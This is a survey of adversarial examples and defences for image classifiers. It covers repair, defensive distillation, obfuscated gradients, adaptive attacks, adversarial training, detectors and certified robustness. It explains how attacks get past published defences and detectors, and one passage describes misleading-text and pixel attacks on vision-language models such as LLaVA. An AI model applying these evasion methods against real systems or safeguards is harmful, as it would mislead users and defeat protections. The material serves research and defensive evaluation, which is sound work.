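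Some repairs guarantee that the network will classify a listed set of inputs correctly. For networks built from simple units such as ReLU, the guarantee can cover infinitely many inputs, including every mixture of a clear handwritten digit and its foggy version. In one test, a repair using 100 foggy digits raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings raised accuracy on foggy digits to 79.5% and lowered it on clear ones by 3.2 points, but with other settings it lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points or failed altogether. The guarantee is therefore valuable for the listed inputs, but doesn't ensure the best result on similar ones.

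The method did best on a small network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. After a repair on ten flat slices of its input space, the network gave correct advice on 5,176 of 5,466 other inputs that it had got wrong. It made no new errors on 5,466 inputs that it had got right, whereas fine-tuning caused 650.

### Did knowing the cause help?

Knowing the cause helped most when examples were scarce. The fairest comparison is Santurkar and colleagues' police van test, which gave editing and fine-tuning the same single photograph. Only editing worked. SHIFT also succeeded with training data that could not teach the right rule by themselves, but reading 67 features takes work, and training the autoencoders takes a lot of computation. When balanced biographies were available, ordinary training did slightly better than SHIFT on the worst group.

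Hufe and colleagues compared their method of switching off heads in CLIP with Defense-Prefix, which learns an addition to the class names that makes CLIP less sensitive to written words. On a medium-sized model, both took about six and a half hours to prepare. Switching off heads was more accurate on two of three sets of attack photographs, by 9 and 5 points, but 22 points less accurate on the third. Blurring the text, which requires no study of the network, did better than switching off heads.

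### Attacking the repaired network

A repaired network can pass tests on old attacks while other errors remain just as close to the original inputs. To check for them, a researcher must search the network again, with the same limit on perturbation size and at least as much effort. If the new search finds errors as easily as before, the repair has only moved the failure region, but if it has to go much further from the inputs, the repair has removed at least part of that region.

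The main tests of these edits didn't use attacks adapted to the repaired models. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used comments altered to fool the original classifiers, and the CLIP studies used images with text that wasn't designed to defeat the repair. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study didn't test adaptive attacks either. An attacker might defeat their selective version with writing faint enough to keep each head's output below the threshold but clear enough to change the label.

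An adaptive attack on the repaired model doesn't need gradients. A reasonable first test would be to try many words, fonts, sizes and positions, and keep whatever works. Hufe and colleagues considered an adaptive attack infeasible because an attacker can't follow a gradient from one written word to another. They also warned that their repair protects only the class token. Systems such as LLaVA take information from the patches too, so written words could still mislead them.

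Researchers have run this kind of test on the Go program KataGo, though it was repaired by retraining rather than by editing its internals. New attackers still beat the repaired versions in most games, usually with variations of the original attack.

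## Defences tested by attack

Most published defences for image classifiers have failed in much the same way as KataGo's. A new defence stops standard attacks at first, but then someone designs an adaptive attack, which takes account of how the defence works, and finds that the errors remain. Adversarial training is the main exception, because stronger attacks have lowered its original results only slightly.

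### Defensive distillation

A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

Here zᵢ is the score for class i, and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used it to build a defence:

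1. Train a network with T set to a high value, such as 100.
2. Run the network on its training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design and at the same temperature to reproduce those probabilities.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues explained that distillation had made the gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰.

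The gradients shrink because the second network learns to make up for the division by T, so its scores become about 100 times as large. Suppose an ordinary network scores a picture 8 for "frog" and 2 for "truck". The probability of "truck" is then about 0.0025, and the loss has a usable gradient. The distilled network's scores would be about 800 and 200, which makes the probability of "truck" less than 10⁻²⁶⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the gradient to zero, even though multiplying every score by 100 doesn't move the decision boundary. Croce and Hein later found the same rounding problem in another network.

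Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reduced the scores again before applying softmax. With two other small changes, a standard attack then produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they designed new attacks that work with the scores instead of the probabilities. One of them minimises the size of the change plus a multiple of

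(highest score of any other class) − (score of the target class)

which doesn't flatten out when the network is very confident. These attacks succeeded on every image they tried, on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. An older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the average distance from the images to the errors found by their own L2 attack hardly changed (correlation with temperature −0.05). Higher temperatures made errors harder for the older attack to find but did not move them further away.

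### Hidden gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

The gradients failed for three reasons, each of which has a remedy:

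- Some defences include a step that changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. The attacker runs the real defence but uses a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- Some defences make random choices, so the gradient differs from run to run. The attacker averages it over many runs.
- Some defences repeat a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker approximates the whole computation, or searches only among inputs that it leaves unchanged.

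A defence called thermometer encoding shows how the first problem arises. It replaces each pixel value between 0 and 1 with a row of digits, one for each level that the value might pass. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. But raising a pixel from 0.69 to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a 1, which changes the network's input. With a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, an attacker can change the code of more than half of all possible pixel values, but can't use the zero gradient to find which of these changes would help.

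To recover a useful direction, Athalye and colleagues replaced digit k, only when computing the gradient, with

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

This value rises steadily once the pixel value x passes k/10. At x = 0.66, the first six digits now rise with x and the other four stay at zero. If raising those six digits together would increase the loss, the attack makes the pixel brighter. The direction is approximate but good enough over many steps.

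The encoding defence had a reported accuracy of 50% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the new attack reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training added, the reported accuracy was 80%, which fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

The original results already contained a warning. Adversarial examples made on a different network had lowered the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, further than the attack that used the defended network's own weights. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't. Athalye and colleagues list other signs that a search is failing:

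- A one-step attack finds more errors than an attack with many steps.
- Random changes cause errors where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't lead to more errors.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

A defence can also look strong because its proposers did not test an effective attack that they considered impractical. One defence for ImageNet randomly resized each image and added a random border. Its proposers thought it computationally impossible to attack many of the possible sizes and borders at once, and reported 32.8% accuracy under a weaker attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence using gradients averaged over random samples of the sizes and borders, and accuracy fell to 0%.

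### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Almost no one tested new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and reported the results for all 13. Their attacks defeated every defence, and most of the defended networks were no more accurate under attack than a network without the defence.

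Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and usually did better with a simpler attack, such as ordinary gradient steps on a well-chosen loss.

One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to break the gradient. It keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer's outputs are 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, the next layer receives 2.00, 0 and 0. Raising the second output by 0.02 changes this to 0, 2.01 and 0, a jump that the gradient doesn't reveal. Attacks that try random changes can still find such jumps. RobustBench, the public leaderboard of defended networks, lists one version of this defence with 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack,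 but 7.4% after 30 restarts of AutoAttack's random search. It also cites an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that reduced another version's robust accuracy to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, argue in *RobustBench* that a fixed set of attacks usually measures robustness accurately enough if they exclude defences that are hard to test. They accept only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop for each input. They also invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks, and these have changed the ranking.

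### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. The version of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017 looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

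Here f is the network with weights θ, y is the correct label of image x, L is the loss, and δ is any change within the budget. Suppose one set of weights has an average loss of 0.1 on the original images and 5 after the worst allowed changes, while another has losses of 0.4 and 1.2. Ordinary training would select the first set, and adversarial training would select the second.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the algorithm approximates it with PGD:

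1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run the attack on each image. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, making new attacks against the adjusted network.

With ten attack steps, each round of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. If the attack used in training often misses errors, the network learns to resist only that attack, as happened when thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found several other defences that made adversarial training worse for this reason. Established methods can have the same problem. According to the literature review in *Auto-ART* (2026), TRADES, a popular variant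 that balances the loss on original images against the loss on altered ones, can hide gradients at some settings.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty steps of PGD. RobustBench lists a network from the same paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, with 87.14% clean accuracy. Stronger attacks have therefore lowered the reported robust accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, whereas many defences of the same period lost all of theirs.

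### The present record

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a network with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack as the most robust on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. It is an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues with an added step called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal features. The original network scores 73.71%. An adaptive attack that approximates the gradient of the added step reduces the modified network's score to 73.10%, slightly below the original's.

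The record is therefore 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The same happens in the other three categories that Bunzel covers. The table compares the AutoAttack scores in *VanillaBench* with the lower scores that Croce and colleagues list after further attacks.

| Dataset and budget | MeanSparse network under AutoAttack | Same network, best known attack | Highest score after best known attack |
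|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

One defence added a smoothly evolving block, called a neural ODE, to an adversarially trained network. The defended network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, a standard test, compared with 66.56% for the original network. When researchers attacked the original network and tested the defended one on the altered images, its score fell to 64.20%. The defence had therefore raised the AutoAttack score by almost five points while making the network less robust.

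### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but don't say how accurate the network would have been without the defence. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained networks in the four categories:

gap = clean accuracy of the robust network − clean accuracy of a standard network

The result depends on which standard network is the reference, so Bunzel used several. One is the most accurate network on a public leaderboard, and another is the median network there. Both can differ from the robust network in size, design and training data. A third is the best network published by the same year, which gives almost the same result as the first because the best CIFAR networks date from 2019 and 2020.

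A standard network of the same design is the most informative reference. Bunzel found an exact match for 90 networks and used a network of similar design for another 94. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best network | Gap to median network | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
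| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Even the last column doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the standard accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training methods and data. Many robust networks also learned from extra images, which could make the loss of accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is.

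The averages include many old and weak networks. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, the ten most robust networks have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, about 6 points above the mean for the whole group and 5.85 points below the best standard network. Clean and robust accuracy have therefore improved together across published networks. This is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' proof that some data impose a trade-off between the two, because a trade-off limits only the best possible combination, and these networks may not have reached that limit.

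The record network's loss of clean accuracy also depends on which standard network it is compared with. Its clean accuracy of 93.68% is 5.8 points below the best standard network's 99.50%, but only 1.1 points below that of the smaller standard network that RobustBench lists for comparison.

### How far more data and computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues reached the record partly by working out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more training images. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to the loss:

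loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The loss combines performance on original and attacked images. Adding parameters shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither affects E. B and E can also vary with how closely the synthetic images resembled real ones, since poorer images gave worse results.

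With good images, the formula implies that network size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate. For example, with 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and train on about 11 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. It reached 70.69%, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of training computation.

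The forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90% comes from this formula. Even with unlimited perfect images, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. That many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

This forecast extends the measured trend by a factor of almost a billion, so its details are very uncertain. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same kind of training, though Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient methods. Their similar estimate of human accuracy comes from only three people, all members of the research team. They judged that 727 of the 10,000 altered test images no longer fitted their labels. Leaving these out raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

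### Robustness to other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests robust networks against attacks that change only a few pixels but can change those completely. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist small L2 changes, kept 83.68% accuracy on the RobustBench test for such changes. Its accuracy fell to about 10% or less when an attacker could change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. A network trained against few-pixel attacks still labelled roughly a third of the images correctly.

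The two tests permit very different changes. Changing all three colour values of 20 pixels from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of √60, or 7.7, about 15 times the first network's limit of 0.5. That network hasn't failed at its training task, but an attacker has no reason to stay within the limit.

Adversarial training has mixed effects on how well networks handle ordinary changes in an image. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A standard network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, but three networks trained against L∞ attacks scored 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%. One explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog obscures. Adversarial training usually improves average accuracy across many kinds of corruption, including blur and noise. One L∞-trained network averaged 82.82%, compared with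 73.46% for a standard network, although the L∞-trained network had also learned from extra images.

An attacker who can choose the kind of change to make to an input does much better than any single test suggests. *Auto-ART* describes the MultiRobustBench benchmark, which tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across all attacks and strengths, the models did worse than random guessing.

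### Cleaning and detecting altered images

Purification defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the alteration from an input before classifying it. PixelDefend, one of the defences in the 2018 study, used a model that estimates how probable an image is. It searched within the budget for a more probable version of the input and passed that to the classifier. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and thought it impractical to compute gradients through such a long search.

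Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend without computing gradients through its cleaning step. A cleaned image is nearly the same as the input, so they computed the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applied it to the input. This reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

Defense-GAN tries to remove adversarial changes by replacing each input with a similar image from a generator trained on normal images. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the generator could produce, so even a perfect version of this process would leave them unchanged. The actual process was imperfect and disrupted some of the attacks, but the attacks still fooled the full defence on 45% of MNIST images.

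Other defences try to detect altered images and reject them. An attacker must then fool both the network and the detector, which the same kind of search can do. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors in early work. Tramèr and colleagues describe a method that works against many detectors. To disguise a frog as a truck, the attacker picks a normal photograph of a truck and alters the frog image until the activations it produces in one of the network's layers match the truck's. A detector that examines those activations then finds nothing unusual.

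In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a multi-scale ensemble, which gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. The defence did about as well as leading adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack, and attacks on it produced images that resembled the target class, which seemed to confirm that it was robust. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr retested it later that year and found that the random noise and the method of combining predictions had hidden the gradients. Their adaptive attacks removed most of the apparent robustness.

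*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for another randomised defence, which would beat the record if the tests were equivalent. The test was a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. Averaging deals with one known cause of hidden gradients, but the attack wasn't designed for this defence. RobustBench excludes randomised networks because similar defences have often turned out weaker than they seemed.

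### More computation for each input

Some recent models can spend more computation on a difficult input by reasoning longer before they answer. Safeguards on language models have also weakened under adaptive testing, so researchers have asked whether longer reasoning would make models harder to attack. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues, which found that longer reasoning helped against many attacks on text. It helped less against altered images, where the attack's success rate on a model called o1-v fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of computation shown.

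McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps only if the model can still interpret the altered image. They compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, with no, moderate and extensive adversarial training. Each received a picture containing text designed to mislead it, and an attacker altered the pixels to make a chosen answer more likely. In some runs, they told the model to ignore text in the picture. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the attack was further from succeeding.

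| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction clearly helped only the most robust model. Each figure is an average of just two runs, and the loss doesn't translate directly into a success rate. But a test on a newer reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, gave a similar result. Longer reasoning made it only slightly more robust until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. The same extra reasoning then helped considerably.

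## Proofs that no error lies near an input

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given image. If the proof is correct, no future attack within that distance can work.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether any permitted change to the input alters the network's answer. A conservative method either proves that no permitted change does so or is inconclusive, and it may be inconclusive even when no such change exists.

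Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which someone has proved that no change within the budget alters the label. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under an attack, which is the upper bound.

An exact method can narrow the gap. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to certify. With an L∞ budget of 2/255, a verification program certified 66.04% of test images and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.58%, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a similar network trained for a budget of 8/255, it is between 35.49% and 36.83%.

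The record accuracy under attack at 8/255 is 73.71%, about twice the certified figure. That network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, compared with 57.19% for the certified network. Developers who want a proof at this perturbation size currently have to accept a large loss of accuracy.

### Interval bounds on a network with two hidden units

Interval bound propagation, a simple conservative method, works out the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Suppose a network has two inputs and computes

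h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂

It answers "frog" if m is positive and "truck" otherwise. For the input (0.6, 0.4), m is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the answer is "frog". If an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, the method proceeds as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. h₂ is largest when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.3, and smallest when both are 0.5, so it lies between 0 and 0.4.
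4. m is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

These few sums prove that the network answers "frog" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

With a budget of 0.25, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.7, so the lower limit for m is −0.2 and the method cannot rule out an error, even though the box contains none. The limit is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.35, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.85. For this input, interval bounds can rule out errors only for budgets below 0.2, although the decision boundary is 0.4 away.

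In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer. Some developers include the interval bounds in the training loss, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. The best verification programs also use tighter bounds, which express each unit's limits as linear functions of the inputs and so account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same inputs.

### Splitting the problem into cases

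A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once it is clear which of these each unit does, the whole network is linear and easy to check. With the budget of 0.25, only h₂ is undecided, so there are two cases:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.3.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ is 0 and m = x₁ + x₂, which is more than 0.7.

Since m is positive in both cases, the answer is always "frog". Splitting has proved what interval bounds could not.

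With enough time, this approach always gives an answer, but n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues reduced the work with a solver they described in *Reluplex* (2017). As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets the inputs and outputs of ReLU units disagree temporarily, corrects them as it goes, and splits a unit into cases only when it has to. It could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods. Many current programs split one unit at a time, compute new bounds for each half, and discard a half as soon as its bounds rule out an error.

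Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed error by running the network, but a method that always found errors efficiently would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can check this condition:

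1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

The result is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for every other combination. More units can check the other conditions and reject inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. Whether the network can produce a particular output then depends on whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the hardest cases must be. To estimate that, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2 to the power cn steps, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any lower limit on verification time that relied on the hypothesis has lost that support, but the NP-completeness result never depended on it.

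The refutation won't speed up verification in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

### Which networks verifiers could handle in 2026

Thirteen programs entered the 2026 verification competition. The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding an input that violated it in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108 problems.

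The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

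Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves few units undecided. The transformers have just two or three layers and are tested with a budget of 1/255, but they contain operations that don't split into linear cases. The organisers of that benchmark also removed the images that were easy to certify. These results therefore don't show that anyone can certify an arbitrary network with 138 million parameters against changes to the whole image.

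### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network's units at all. They take any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to give to x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every input number. Suppose f gives the most likely class with a probability of at least p_A, and each other class with a probability of at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer after any change with an L2 norm below

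R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326. The radius R is then 0.25 × 4.652, or 1.16.

To see why this works, suppose there are two classes and f labels 99% of an image's noisy copies "frog". When an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so f's answers on the old one limit how far the share labeled "frog" can fall in the new one.

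In the worst case, the 1% of the old cloud that f gets wrong lies where the new cloud is densest compared with the old. That ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and doesn't change in any perpendicular direction. The worst possible f therefore has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ and mislabels everything beyond it. The share of the new cloud that this f still labels "frog" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

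where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the change. The share is 91% for a change of 0.5, 63% for a change of 1, and exactly half for a change of 1.16. Every other f with the same p_A does at least as well, so g must answer "frog" for any change smaller than 1.16. The argument makes no assumptions about how f works, which is why it applies to networks of any size.

With two classes, the radius formula is the one Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here it gives a guarantee, but only for g, so the original classifier f may still have an adversarial example very close to the image.

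### Estimating the probabilities, and abstaining

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how often it gives that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus that limit for p_B.
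4. If the limit is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, f's error rate in the noise could still be as high as about 7 in 100,000, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/n bound for a test set at 95% confidence. The certified radius can therefore be at most about 3.8σ, however robust g is.

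Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies of the image. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain often, though rarely answer wrongly, by moving images to points where two classes are almost equally likely.

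More noise allows larger certified radii but makes objects harder to recognise. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

Designers can also build a network whose output changes slowly everywhere. If the gap between the top two class scores can change by at most K for each unit of L2 distance, and the gap for an image is m, no change to the image smaller than m/K can make the second class win. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that this guarantee requires only one run of the network.

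Finding a small enough K is difficult. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a valid limit for the whole network, but ten layers that could each double a change give a limit of 1,024. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore trained networks of up to 2 billion parameters with weights that rotate or reflect a layer's activations without stretching them. The table compares their results with those in the competition report.

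| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
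| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

An L2 budget of 0.14 is so small that, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each colour value by less than one step out of 255.

Randomised smoothing had already given correct, certified answers at a radius of 1 for 37% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images in 2019. Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security because its certificates can be wrong and take thousands of runs. The amount of computation is a serious objection, but a 0.1% risk of a wrong certificate seems minor when their own network fails to give a correct, certified answer for 78% of images.

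### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that it is right. If a network labels a photograph of a frog "truck", a certificate can prove that it gives every similar image the same wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes these cases because researchers know the correct labels of the test images, but users usually have no correct label to check against. Even when the original answer is right, a certificate can guarantee an error nearby. If a permitted change turns a 3 into an 8, the certified classifier must still answer 3.

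Each certificate also covers the surroundings of only one input. Certifying 10,000 test images does not prove that the next photograph is safe, but it does estimate how often new photographs of the same kind would be. A system can partly solve this by computing a certificate for each input it receives. If the certified radius is 0.5, an attacker who moved the input by less than that cannot have changed the answer.

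The proofs also don't cover changes outside the chosen norm bound. The L2 radius of 1.16 doesn't cover turning one black pixel white, which has a norm of 1.73. It covers changing every colour value by about 5 steps out of 255 in a CIFAR-10 image, but by less than one step in a 224×224 image. It also doesn't cover most rotations, stickers or fog.

Verifiers can also handle other kinds of change that can be expressed in numbers. One set of competition problems covers tiny camera movements, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stayed the same in 93 of 100 cases. Another set covers text. Its designers converted a sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of numbers, then drew the smallest box that contained them all. α,β-CROWN proved that 418 of 1,080 boxes contained no error and found errors in the other 662. Some of those errors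 may never occur, because many points in a box don't correspond to any sentence.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof may treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. A network that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 therefore outputs 0, although a verifier using exact arithmetic would prove that it outputs 1.

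In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that violated the guarantees an exact verifier had given for a trained network. They also built networks that made a conservative verifier give wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image. It recommends interval arithmetic, in which each calculation returns a range certain to contain the exact result.

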